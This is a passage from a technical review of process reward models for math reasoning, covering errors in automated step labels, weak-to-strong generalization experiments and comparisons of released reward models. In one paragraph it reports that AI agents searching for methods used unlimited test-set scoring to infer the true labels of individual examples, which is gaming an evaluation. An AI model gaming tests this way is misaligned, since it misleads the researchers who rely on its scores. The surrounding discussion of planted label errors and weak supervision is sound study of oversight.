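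A judge can overlook a mistake even though it doesn't depend on how a solution ends. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge that Zhang and colleagues used to label their training data, passed 90.9% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but located the first error in 36.6% of the flawed ones. On GSM8K, it passed 96.9% of the correct solutions and located the first error in 62.8% of the flawed ones. As problems get harder, this judge still approves correct solutions at nearly the same rate but finds far fewer errors.

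Those figures come from a majority vote over eight answers per solution. Voting removes much of the random error in single answers, so most of the remaining errors are probably ones the judge would repeat.

Some other judges would mark more of the real errors than the Qwen judge, but would also raise many more false alarms. On Omni-MATH, GPT-4o located 45.2% of first errors but passed only 65.6% of flawless solutions. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, located 55.7% and passed 68.0%. OpenAI's o1-mini did well on both measures, locating 74.8% of first errors and passing 91.7% of flawless solutions.

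All of these models date from 2024, and newer judges are much better, at least on mathematics. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 recent problems from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most of the problems asked for a proof or other open-ended answer. Mathematicians then marked all 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions and judged 42% of the steps incorrect.

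GPT-5 got an F1 score of 85.8 when judging single steps, compared with 83.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 26.4 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The score is calculated as in ProcessBench, but from accuracies on correct and incorrect steps. Pandit and colleagues attribute the low scores to weak judges marking nearly every step as correct. The Qwen model's two accuracies averaged 56.0%, which, combined with its F1 score, implies that it accepted about 97% of the correct steps and about 85% of the incorrect ones, so its labels on problems like these would give a reward model almost no information about errors.

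Finding exactly where the first error occurred was harder. GPT-5's score fell to 69.7 and the Qwen model's to 16.4. GPT-5 had written some of the solutions it judged, so its score partly reflects how well it checks its own work.

Recent judges do worse outside mathematics. *CatchBench* (2026) gave eleven language models the records of 126 failed runs by AI agents and asked each to name the decisive mistaken step. The best, GPT-5.5, chose the same step as people did in 45.2% of runs, and seven others scored at least 33.3%. With 126 runs, chance could move any of these figures by eight or nine percentage points. The test also cut steps off at 1,500 characters, which affected about a quarter of them, so the judges sometimes lacked text that might have contained the mistake. Still, a developer who used any of these models to label agent training data this way would probably get the wrong step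 more often than the right one.

Zhang and colleagues provide a way to check the labels without human annotation. They labelled the same 860,000 samples by rollouts and with the Qwen judge, and kept only the roughly 40% on which both methods agreed where the error was. At least one method must be wrong on each of the remaining samples, so the two error rates add up to at least about 60%, and the worse method is wrong on at least about 30% of all samples. The real rates could be higher because both methods can agree on a wrong label, for example when the judge overlooks an error that the completer works around.

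### Mistakes in the human labels

The other figures treat human labels as the truth, but people make mistakes too. The first three experts agreed on 95.9% of the error-free grade-school solutions kept in ProcessBench, but on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. Zheng and colleagues warn that some labels may be wrong, especially on olympiad problems, and that the solutions they discarded for lack of agreement may include the most difficult ones. If so, the audits leave out the cases where automated labels are probably least accurate.

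Other teams had the same problem with easier material. Uesato and colleagues removed about 20% of their grade-school data in cleaning and reported significant noise in their measurements of how often reasoning was faulty. They gave those measurements as ranges, with one end counting mistakes found by either annotator and the other counting only mistakes found by both. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of scientific and logical reasoning, three annotators marked each solution and two had to agree. Even under this looser rule, the team discarded about 15% of the data.

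The PRM800K labels behind Xie and colleagues' table are imperfect too. Labellers needed 75% to pass the entry test. Lightman and colleagues then kept testing them with 10 to 20 control problems in each round and removed those whose quality fell too far. We should therefore expect even a perfect labeller to disagree with some of these labels.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a wrong step. PRM800K's labellers were instructed to accept a step only if it was appropriate, reasonable and correct, and any computations in it were easy to verify. A true statement that skipped too much working could get a negative mark, and a positive rollout label for it would then count as a false positive. Pandit and colleagues were stricter about steps after an error, marking every step that relied on an earlier mistake as incorrect. An automated labeller that follows one benchmark's convention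 can therefore score lower on another.

Careful labeling is possible but slow. The Hard2Verify labels went through three rounds of review and took more than 500 hours of work, about 16 minutes per step.

Rollout labels also inherit mistakes from the reference answers. When Ding and colleagues added some synthetic problems to their training data, the reward model got significantly worse, and they suspect that many of these problems had no solution or a wrong reference answer. If the reference answer is wrong, a completer that reasons perfectly is marked wrong every time, and sampling more continuations doesn't correct the label.

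Human error is unlikely to account for the main findings, however. On Omni-MATH, o1-mini put the first error where the experts did in three quarters of the flawed solutions and found no error in more than nine tenths of the flawless ones. That much agreement would be unlikely if a large share of the expert marks were wrong, unless the model made the same mistakes as the experts. The audits may be off by several percentage points, but rollout labels disagree with the experts on half of all solutions, so a great many of those labels must be wrong.

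### From the labels to the reward model

The audits therefore support the first of the three claims about automated labels, that their errors follow patterns, but they cannot test whether the reward model repeats those errors on new steps, which is the second claim.

An example from Xie and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell from individual cases whether a reward model learned a mistake from its labels. A solution factors 10101 into 3, 7 and 481 and treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. A reward model trained on plain rollout labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100. It might have learned from its labels to accept such claims, or it might have failed to detect that 481 has factors, which could happen to a small model even with perfect labels. The same base model gave the step 42.6 after training on the filtered labels, so the labels probably made a difference. But to show that the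 first model copied a mistake from its labels, one would also need to know how similar steps were labelled in the training data.

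## Experiments that plant known errors in the teacher's labels

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by choosing the labelling errors themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ran the most informative experiments of this kind at OpenAI, as part of a larger study, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The study was about whether people could supervise AI models more capable than themselves, not about step labels, and it used a small language model to stand in for the people.

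### Training strong models on a weak model's labels

All the models had GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. For most tasks, Burns and colleagues divided the labelled data in half. A small model learned the task from the true labels in the first half and then labelled the second half. A larger model, the student, learned only from the small model's labels. Another copy of the larger model learned from true labels, to show how well it could do with a perfect teacher.

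They scored each student by its performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the copy trained on true labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the copy. A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would also be right 60% of the time, so it would recover none of the gap.

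The researchers used three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 public language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text, which they turned into yes-or-no questions. The second was chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move. The third was the reward modelling behind ChatGPT, where the model had to predict which of two replies people preferred. This kind of reward model scores a whole reply instead of a single step.

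Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but the margins varied widely. On the language datasets, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with the weakest teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. In chess, recovery was close to zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size.

Reward modelling, the task most like scoring steps, gave the worst results. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the teacher was not much smaller than the student. They recovered roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more if they first trained on the text of the conversations, without preference labels. Burns and colleagues list the difference between the language tasks and reward modelling as an open question.

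A low recovery might mean that the student copied its teacher's errors, or that it learned too little about what people prefer. The researchers therefore looked for more direct signs of copying.

### Signs that students copied their teachers

When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy on the reward modelling task often rose early in training, then started to fall well before it had seen every training example once. Because it was still seeing new examples, it cannot have been memorizing individual labels and must have been learning something general about how its teacher went wrong.

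If the researchers had stopped training at the best point, recovery would have been about 5 percentage points higher on reward modelling and 15 points higher on the language tasks. Finding that point requires true labels, which a developer relying on an automated teacher doesn't have. On the language tasks, stopping when the student best matched held-out labels from the teacher left recovery 10 points lower than stopping at the best point.

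*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports a similar drift in much smaller open models, with a teacher of 70 million parameters and students of 160 million to 1 billion. The students' accuracy fell towards the teacher's with more passes over the data. However, repeated passes also let a student memorize wrong labels, which it can do without repeating the errors elsewhere. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes students that fit their teacher's mistakes on the training data and still do better on new examples. Testing whether a student has learned the teacher's kind of mistake therefore requires new examples.

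Burns and colleagues also measured how often student and teacher gave the same answer on test questions. With ordinary training, this agreement was consistently high and often noticeably above the teacher's accuracy. Agreement exceeds the teacher's accuracy when the student repeats more of the teacher's errors than it makes on questions the teacher got right. For example, suppose that out of 100 yes-or-no questions the teacher gets 70 right, the student gets 76 right, and the two agree on 80. The student must then have repeated 17 of the teacher's 30 errors and made 7 new ones.

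Some of that overlap would occur without copying, because a student trained on true labels could also miss hard questions that its teacher got wrong. A fair test compares the student with a copy trained on true labels. If the student's errors overlap more with the teacher's than the copy's errors do, the extra overlap must come from the labels.

Burns and colleagues were surprised to find that larger students agreed with their teacher's errors less than smaller students did, although the larger students had more capacity to imitate the teacher and were trained to do so. The researchers suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least from limited data.

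Part of this has a simpler explanation. On a yes-or-no question, any student that answers incorrectly when the teacher is wrong also agrees with the teacher, so a student that knows more answers will automatically appear to copy less. The chess results are less open to this objection because a move can be wrong in many ways, and there too overall agreement fell as students got larger.

These results are consistent with the falling accuracy of large students during training. A large student may quickly become more accurate than its teacher, then lose part of that advantage, and still finish with fewer of the teacher's errors than a small student that was never much more accurate than the teacher.

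A student that gives its teacher's wrong answers does not necessarily lose the knowledge needed for the right ones. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. On a subset of the language datasets, a probe trained on true labels was 72% accurate on the original pretrained model and 78% accurate on the same model after training on the weak teacher's labels. Training the full model on true labels gave 82%. Training on the flawed labels had therefore made correct answers easier to extract from the model's activations, even though its outputs partly followed the teacher.

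### A loss that lets the student disagree

If the student already knows better than its teacher, training might encourage it to trust itself. Burns and colleagues did this by adding a second term to the usual cross-entropy loss:

(1 − α) × [cross-entropy with the teacher's label] + α × [cross-entropy with the student's own verdict]

The formula is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the teacher's label and the student's verdict, where the verdict is the student's current score rounded to 1 or 0 and α is its weight. Suppose the teacher gives an answer a 0.9 chance of being correct, the student's verdict is 0, and α is 0.75. The blended label is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.225, so training pushes the student towards rejecting an answer that the teacher accepted. The researchers raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5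 for the others.

With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this confidence loss increased the median recovery on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. Agreement with the teacher fell, mostly because the students repeated fewer of its mistakes. In a few settings, the students matched the true answers more often than the labels they had trained on, which is good evidence that copying the teacher had limited their accuracy. For smaller students, the loss was slightly worse than ordinary training. This makes sense because a student with little knowledge of the task gains nothing from reinforcing its own predictions.

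EleutherAI found a much weaker effect when it used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters as the teacher and a Llama model with 8 billion as the student. The student beat the teacher on all 21 language datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of them, but a one-sided test of the average difference gave p = 0.135, so chance could account for the difference. EleutherAI notes that Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit at about these sizes.

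In the OpenAI experiments, Burns and colleagues also tried to discourage imitation with stronger weight decay, dropout, low-rank updates and a loss designed for noisy labels, but none of these helped significantly. In another test, they rewarded the student for answering rephrased questions consistently. The theory of Lang and colleagues suggests that this should correct isolated errors, but Burns and colleagues saw no improvement on the datasets they tried. These tests were preliminary, and better tuning might change some of the results.

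Applying the confidence loss to step labels would raise another problem. To stop the student from drifting towards one answer, Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes". This worked because they had balanced their datasets, but the share of correct steps varies with the problems and the model that wrote the solutions. For unbalanced data, they recommend calculating the share from the teacher's predictions. A lenient judge's predictions would overestimate the share of correct steps, and the loss would then train the student to be lenient too.

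### Changing the kind of error while keeping the rate

The experiments described so far used whatever errors a small model made. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues controlled the errors directly, which makes it possible to identify what causes the copying.

They began with a case where the student could imitate its teacher perfectly. They ran questions from SciQ, a set of science questions, through a medium-sized model and recorded its internal activations for each question as a long list of numbers. The teachers were linear classifiers that used only the first part of the list. The student was a linear classifier that used the whole list, so it could reproduce any of the teachers exactly by ignoring the extra numbers. The teachers learned from 10,000 questions and labelled another 13,000 for the student.

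The student barely improved on its teachers, despite having more information. On test questions, its answers matched theirs much more often than theirs were correct. The match rate did not reach 100%, probably because the data were limited and the training included a mild penalty on large weights.

The researchers then replaced each teacher's labels with true labels, flipping enough of them at random to match that teacher's accuracy. This time, the same student became substantially more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

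Finally, they combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a teacher that saw 300 of the numbers. The student trained on these labels was about as accurate as the teacher had been before the flips. It had filtered out the random flips but learned the teacher's own errors. This agrees with Li and Cai's result for linear students, since this student could represent all of those errors.

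These results match the theory of the random teacher and the teacher with a blind spot. They also establish the cause more firmly than the earlier comparisons, because the experiments varied only the kind of error and kept the student, the questions and the error rate the same. But the student was a linear classifier on fixed activations, which is much simpler than a language model with all its weights trained.

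A second set of experiments used full language models. For each dataset, the researchers created five sets of labels with the same error rate as the weak teacher. They flipped labels at random in the first set, on the longest prompts in the second, and on the shortest prompts in the third. In the fourth, they flipped labels on the examples where a strong model trained on true labels was least confident, and in the fifth, on those where it was most confidently correct.

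Recovery varied widely between these sets of labels even though they were equally accurate. Students trained on randomly flipped labels often kept improving throughout training, while those trained on a real weak teacher's labels often improved at first and then began to learn its errors. Students learned the errors much faster when the errors fell on the longest prompts.

Length is easy for a model to detect, so the student only had to learn that labels on long prompts are reversed. A real teacher is unlikely to make errors in this pattern, and Burns and colleagues acknowledge that artificial error patterns are a poor guide to human ones. Still, errors in rollout labels correlate with the difficulty of the problem, which students can also detect.

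In the last experiment, the researchers made the weak teacher as easy as possible to imitate by adding a sentence to every prompt in which the writer says they think the answer is correct, or incorrect, and asks for the model's view. This opinion always matched the weak teacher's label. Average recovery fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 ± 0.003. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046 ± 0.108. Both results are compatible with no recovery.

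These students were large pretrained models that had beaten their teachers on the same tasks without the added sentence. They were capable of doing better, but imitating the teacher gave a lower loss and was very easy to learn. The result is an extreme case, because a process reward model is never given its teacher's verdict in the text of a new solution. It shows that a student's greater ability may matter little when the teacher's errors are easy to predict. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) makes a related distinction in reinforcement learning between randomly flipped labels and wrong labels that follow the model's own errors.

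### How far the results apply to newer models and reward models

Burns and colleagues' experiments show that a student can learn its teacher's predictable errors, but not how often this happens with step labels. The questions in their experiments were independent of each other, whereas the correctness of a step depends on the steps before it. Their teachers were also always smaller than their students. A model that labels steps can be as large as its student or larger, and a student that has less knowledge than its teacher has little basis for correcting the teacher's errors.

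The models are also old, and it isn't obvious how newer ones would differ. A stronger student may be able to produce more of the right answers, but it may also be better at predicting its teacher's labels. Burns and colleagues worried that this made their results too optimistic. They also worried that similar questions, with answers, might have appeared in the students' pretraining text. To check, they used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to label pictures for newer vision models that had never trained on labelled images. These students still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap, so the gains don't depend entirely on answers having appeared in pretraining.

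In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues repeated the basic design at Anthropic with newer models: a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student. The tasks were predicting which chat replies people prefer, checking answers to mathematics problems, and checking code. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on the chat task, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Most standard methods recovered only around 20% across the three tasks, and checking mathematics was not much easier for the reward models than the other two.

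The team then had AI agents search for better methods, and the agents reached 97% on the chat task within five days. This figure may be too high, because the agents could submit unlimited attempts for scoring on the test set, and some used the scores to work out the true labels of individual examples. The best method also worked on the mathematics and code tasks. But when the researchers applied another of the agents' leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production data, accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

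In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied how reward models trained on a weak teacher's labels perform on different data. They used three datasets of preferences about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. On each dataset, a teacher with 1 to 2 billion parameters labelled the training examples for a student with 8 billion. They did this with both Llama and Qwen models, and tested every student on its own dataset and on the other two of the same type.

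With ordinary training, the student outperformed its teacher on their shared dataset in nine of the twelve cases. The three exceptions were all Qwen models. In the worst of them, the student was 72.7% accurate, compared with 75.7% for its teacher and 79.2% for a copy of the student trained on true labels.

The six Llama students recovered between 32% and 146% of the gap, far more than Burns and colleagues' 10%. These percentages are hard to compare, though, because the gaps were small. In one Qwen case, the teacher was 71.05% accurate and the copy trained on true labels was 71.31% accurate, so a student with 71.50% accuracy counted as recovering 173% of the gap. In UltraFeedback, one of the datasets, the preferences treated as true come from GPT-4, so the results on it partly measure agreement with another automated teacher.

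The averages in percentage points are more useful. The next table shows how far the students fall short, on average, of a strong model trained on true labels from the dataset being tested. It gives this shortfall for the students' own dataset and for the other datasets. The last column shows how much of the shortfall on other datasets is due to the weak teacher's labels.

| Training method | Shortfall on own dataset | Shortfall on other datasets | Part due to the teacher's labels |
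|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.01 | 6.37 | 1.15 |
| Confidence loss | 1.56 | 6.27 | 1.05 |
| SEAM | 8.73 | 8.05 | 2.83 |
| ANCHOR | −0.11 | 5.45 | 0.23 |

SEAM has the strong model write reasons to help the weak teacher choose its labels. Le and colleagues' ANCHOR penalizes the student when its internal activations move too far from those of the original pretrained model. Its good results suggest that some of the harm from weak labels comes from overwriting useful knowledge, and that limiting the change in activations can prevent this.

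The teacher does not cause the remaining 5.22 points of each shortfall on other datasets, because a strong model trained on true labels from the first dataset falls short by the same amount on the second. Attributing the ordinary students' whole shortfall on new data to the teacher would overestimate its effect more than fivefold. The same mistake is easy to make with process reward models, because developers often train them on school and competition problems and test them on olympiad ones.

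The average accuracy loss of about one point is reassuring for ordinary reward models, but it doesn't measure how often a student copies its teacher's errors. A student can copy many errors and make up for them by correcting others.

### Planted errors in worked solutions

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, planted errors in the training data of a process reward model. Their method needs only one label per solution, normally whether the final answer is right, rather than a label for each step. The model learns which steps are to blame by combining its step scores into a score for the whole solution, with the most suspicious steps weighted most heavily.

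The researchers started with a version of PRM800K in which each solution was labelled by whether people had found an error in it. To imitate solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, they replaced between 5% and 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones and labelled the replacements correct. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on each version of the data and tested it on ProcessBench.

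| Correct solutions replaced by flawed ones | Average ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64.3 |
| 5% | 62.4 |
| 10% | 62.4 |
| 15% | 62.8 |
| 20% | 62.0 |

The model lost only 2.4 points at the highest rate, and most of the loss had already appeared at 5%. The scores don't fall steadily, so differences of half a point are probably noise.

Jia and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to errors of this type, but the labels were still mostly right about flawed solutions. If the dataset had equal numbers of correct and flawed solutions, as its name, PRM800K-BALANCED, suggests, then even at the highest rate only about one flawed solution in six had the wrong label. The researchers also didn't single out one kind of flaw when they planted flawed solutions, so for most kinds of mistake the student would have seen many more examples labelled incorrect than correct. The theory predicts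 that it would go on rejecting them. The experiment doesn't test labels that are wrong nearly every time about one particular kind of step, as real labels can be.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) also planted errors of a recognisable kind, but in the training labels of ordinary reward models rather than in labels for reasoning steps. It flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour long replies and 4.17% to favour flattering ones. The experiment tested whether a statistical method could find the flipped labels, not how far the reward models came to share the bias.

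Two papers try to train better students from flawed labels. *DC-W2S* (2026) applies weak-to-strong training to process reward models for biological reasoning, selecting the most useful part of a noisy dataset. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers teachers and unlabelled data with systematic biases, and proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about.

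None of these studies plants one recognisable kind of error in step labels and then counts how often the trained model repeats it. Researchers could do this without much difficulty. They could start with carefully human-labelled steps, relabel as correct every sign error that a later squaring hides, and leave the other labels unchanged. They would then train one process reward model on these labels and another on the originals, and test both on new problems whose solutions contain the same kind of sign error. If the first model accepted the error much more often than the second, it would have learned the mistake from its labels.

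## Reward models compared by where their labels came from

Another way to study real step labels is to train the same model on labels from different sources and compare the resulting reward models. Zhang and colleagues made the cleanest comparison of this kind, using the 860,000 solutions they had labelled both with rollouts and with a judge.

### The same solutions with different labels

Zhang and colleagues built all the reward models in the comparison from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, replacing its output layer with a small one that scores each step. Qwen mathematics models with 7 and 72 billion parameters wrote the solutions, six to eight per problem. The rollout labels were hard labels based on eight continuations per step, and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They trained another reward model on 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K.

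The average ProcessBench F1 was 56.5 with human labels, 46.5 with judge labels and 40.1 with rollout labels. A reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's 440,000 published samples, which also have rollout labels, scored 28.9.

The averages hide large differences between problem sets. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of flawed solutions in which the model located the first error, and the second is the percentage of flawless solutions it judged correct.

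| Problem set | The judge itself | Student, judge labels | Student, rollout labels | Student, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.8 / 96.9 | 44.0 / 99.0 | 62.3 / 91.2 | 53.1 / 95.3 |
| MATH | 46.3 / 93.1 | 33.5 / 94.8 | 35.2 / 71.9 | 48.0 / 90.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.7 / 92.6 | 24.7 / 97.1 | 12.7 / 41.3 | 35.7 / 87.3 |
| Omni-MATH | 36.6 / 90.9 | 22.3 / 95.4 | 12.1 / 54.4 | 29.8 / 86.3 |

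On grade-school problems, the reward model trained on rollout labels had the highest F1, at 74.0, compared with 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for judge labels. On OlympiadBench, it accepted only 41.3% of the error-free solutions, while the reward model trained on judge labels accepted 97.1%. Both started from the same model and trained on the same solutions, so the labels must account for nearly all of that gap.

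The difference is also in the direction we would expect from the label audits. Ding and colleagues found that rollouts tend to place the first error too early on problems the completer seldom solves. A student that learned this bias would reject correct steps in solutions to hard problems, as this one did. The judge seldom rejects a correct solution but misses most errors on hard problems, and its student does the same. This is good evidence that a teacher's bias reaches the student through real step labels, but it concerns overall error rates and doesn't show that the student repeats particular mistakes.

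The judge's student was more lenient than the judge on all four problem sets. This could be because, in theory, a student accepts every error of a kind that its judge catches less than half the time. The student might also miss more errors because it is about a tenth of the judge's size, or because it scores each step directly, whereas the judge writes out an analysis first.

More rollout labels did not help on hard problems. Increasing the training data from 860,000 samples to 3 million barely changed average F1, which went from 40.1 to 40.2. The reward model improved on GSM8K, from 74.0 to 77.0, but passed even fewer flawless OlympiadBench solutions, down from 41.3% to 28.0%. Random labelling errors should matter less as the data grow, so it looks more like the reward model learned systematic errors in the labels. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the comparison with Math-Shepherd that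 more rollout data can still improve performance, but that comparison also changed the problems, the solutions and the completer.

The advantage of human labels is harder to interpret, because PRM800K contains different solutions. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI mostly selected wrong solutions that their current reward model scored highly. In smaller experiments, they estimated that uniform sampling would need about 2.6 times as much data to match this method. Some of the human labels' advantage may therefore come from better examples. But PRM800K covers only problems from MATH, which should have been a handicap on the olympiad sets, where the model trained on it did best.

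The ranking also depends on the judge, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is weak by current standards. *Cliff* (2026) compared several candidate teachers and found that the most capable one closely agreed with people on where the first error was. That teacher rarely rejected a correct solution and overlooked errors in about 10% of cases. Labels from a judge like that might work as well as human labels, or better.

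### Why best-of-8 gives a different order

When Zhang and colleagues used the same students to choose among eight solutions, the ranking changed. Averaged over seven test sets, the student with rollout labels chose a right answer 65.9% of the time, compared with 65.3% for judge labels and 64.9% for human labels. Taking the most common of the eight answers, without a reward model, scored 66.2%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning, which best-of-8 counts as successes. They took all such solutions from ProcessBench and measured how often each reward model located the error. The model trained on human labels located it in 38.2% of cases, the one trained on judge labels in 26.2%, the one trained on rollout labels in 22.2%, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's data in 3.8%.

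The explanation is plausible, but these percentages are less precise than they look. Each is an unweighted average over four problem sets, and the GSM8K set contains only seven of the 521 solutions. One more detection among those seven would raise a student's average by 3.6 points, which is almost the whole difference between judge and rollout labels. When all 521 solutions are pooled, the student trained on human labels scores 33% and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's data scores 4%, so the small GSM8K set does not explain that gap.

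The reversal may also be partly chance. Most of the rollout student's lead over each of the others came from one test set, Minerva Math. On OlympiadBench, the student with human labels was slightly ahead.

A safer conclusion is that a reward model's best-of-8 score is a poor measure of how well it finds errors. *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared seven released reward models on best-of-8 and on its own test of step-level error detection. The best-of-8 averages all fell between 72.7% and 75.1%. The rank correlation between the two tests was −0.05, where 0 means no relationship. Math-Shepherd's reward model scored slightly higher than Qwen's 7-billion-parameter one on best-of-8 (74.3% to 73.4%) but 18.5 points lower on error detection.

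### Signs that students learned the chance of success

If a student has learned the completer's chance of success, its score for the last step should already reflect the whole solution, so multiplying the scores of all the steps would be a mistake. For example, if one three-step solution's chance of success rises from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.95 and another's stays at 0.7, the products are about 0.23 and 0.34. Multiplying therefore favours the second solution, although the first is more likely to have ended in the right answer.

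Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of turning step scores into a score for the solution. The table gives the resulting best-of-8 accuracy.

| Training labels | Lowest score | Product | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, hard, 860,000 | 64.1 | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| Rollouts, hard, 3 million | 64.0 | 65.5 | 66.9 |
| Rollouts, soft, 3 million | 63.7 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd, 440,000 | 64.9 | 64.3 | 65.4 |
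| Judge, 860,000 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Human, 264,000 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 64.7 |

The last score worked best for all four students with rollout labels, and the lowest score worked best for the other two. This fits the idea that the rollout students had learned to predict success and the others to check steps. But the differences are only a point or two, and the pattern doesn't extend to other teams' models. The last score was never the best for three released models that follow Math-Shepherd's method. For one of them, it was 2.8 points worse than the product of the scores when the solutions came from a 72-billion-parameter model.

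If a model usually gives its lowest score to the last step, which normally states the final answer, it may be judging the answer and not the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found the lowest score on the last step in 44.5% of solutions for Math-Shepherd's own reward model, 42.2% for Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model, and 52.9% and 54.6% for two versions of EurusPRM.

EurusPRM learned from final answers only, and an experiment by Jia and colleagues shows why such training can drift this way. They first tried simply using the highest error score of any step as the predicted chance that the solution was wrong. The model soon gave meaningful scores only at the last step and nearly constant ones before it. The whole solution is visible at the last step, so the model can predict the label there without learning anything about the earlier steps.

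The evidence that rollout labels have the same effect is much weaker. A Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd's data gave its lowest score to the last step in only 9.8% of solutions, compared with 44.5% for Math-Shepherd's own model, which started from Mistral. The starting model or the training details must therefore matter a great deal. The figure for the model trained on human labels was 26.8%. A low score on the last step is also often correct, since that is where a wrong answer appears.

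### Stricter rollout labels made things worse

If completers repairing wrong steps were the main problem with rollout labels, requiring more than one success in eight should help. Zhang and colleagues tried every threshold on their 3 million samples.

F1 stayed at 40.2 when a step needed two successes instead of one to be labeled correct. It then fell steadily, to 36.6 at five successes and 29.5 at all eight. Best-of-8 accuracy also fell slightly, from 65.5% to 64.4%.

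The strict rule accepts a step only if all eight completions succeed. If the completer succeeds from a step with probability p, this happens with probability p⁸, which exceeds one half only if p is above 0.917. In the limit, a student trained on these labels would reject every step from which the completer fails more than about one time in twelve. Under the most lenient rule, it would accept any step with p above 0.083. The strict rule removes many false positives, but it marks most correct steps in hard problems as wrong. The rollout student already rejected too many hard solutions, so making its teacher stricter was likely to do more harm than good.

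*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* argues that steps marked correct because of very few successful completions act like steps with reversed labels, because the completer often succeeded for incidental reasons, such as correcting itself later. In Zhang and colleagues' data, reversing the labels of steps with a single success did not change F1. It should have raised F1 if most of those labels were wrong, so the result suggests that about as many were right as wrong, at least in their effect on the student.

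Students trained on soft labels and on lenient hard labels passed almost the same share of flawless OlympiadBench solutions, 29.2% and 28.0%. This doesn't fit the theory well, because the soft-label student should reject steps with p below 0.5, and so reject far more steps than the other. Real students may be far from the theoretical limit, or the cut-off used to turn scores into verdicts may have hidden the difference.

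### Released models

Released reward models differ in many ways besides their labels, so we can learn less about the effect of labels by comparing them, but they show which errors are common in practice. The next table gives Zhang and colleagues' results on ProcessBench. The middle columns are for Omni-MATH, the hardest of the benchmark's four sets, and the last column is the average F1 over all four.

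| Reward model | Labels | Errors located | Flawless solutions passed | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Rollouts | 14.2% | 73.0% | 31.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Rollouts | 9.6% | 45.2% | 28.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Rollouts | 10.9% | 51.9% | 26.6 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Final answers | 23.1% | 19.1% | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human | 29.8% | 86.1% | 56.5 |
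| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Rollouts and judge | 55.2% | 83.0% | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Rollouts and judge | 64.8% | 78.8% | 78.3 |

The two best models learned only from solutions where rollouts and the judge agreed on where the error was. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists about 1.5 million training samples for the 7-billion-parameter model of the two, and between 253,000 and 445,000 for the three models trained on plain rollout labels, so the amount of data differs as well as its quality.

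Size can also make up for missing step labels. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B is an outcome reward model, but Zhang and colleagues used it to score partial solutions and got an average F1 of 38.9, higher than any of the three released models trained on plain rollout labels.

On easy problems, the models with rollout labels are too lenient. RLHFlow's Mistral model passed 99.0% of the flawless GSM8K solutions but located only 33.8% of the errors. On Omni-MATH, the same model missed about 90% of the errors and also rejected more than half of the flawless solutions.

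Song and colleagues built PRMBench to measure accuracy on single steps. They had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to introduce errors such as contradictions between steps or missing conditions. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 labelled steps. Volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and found the changes valid in over 92% of them. The overall score combines the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps. People scored 83.8 on a sample, the best language model tested scored 68.8, and Qwen's 72-billion-parameter reward model scored 68.2.

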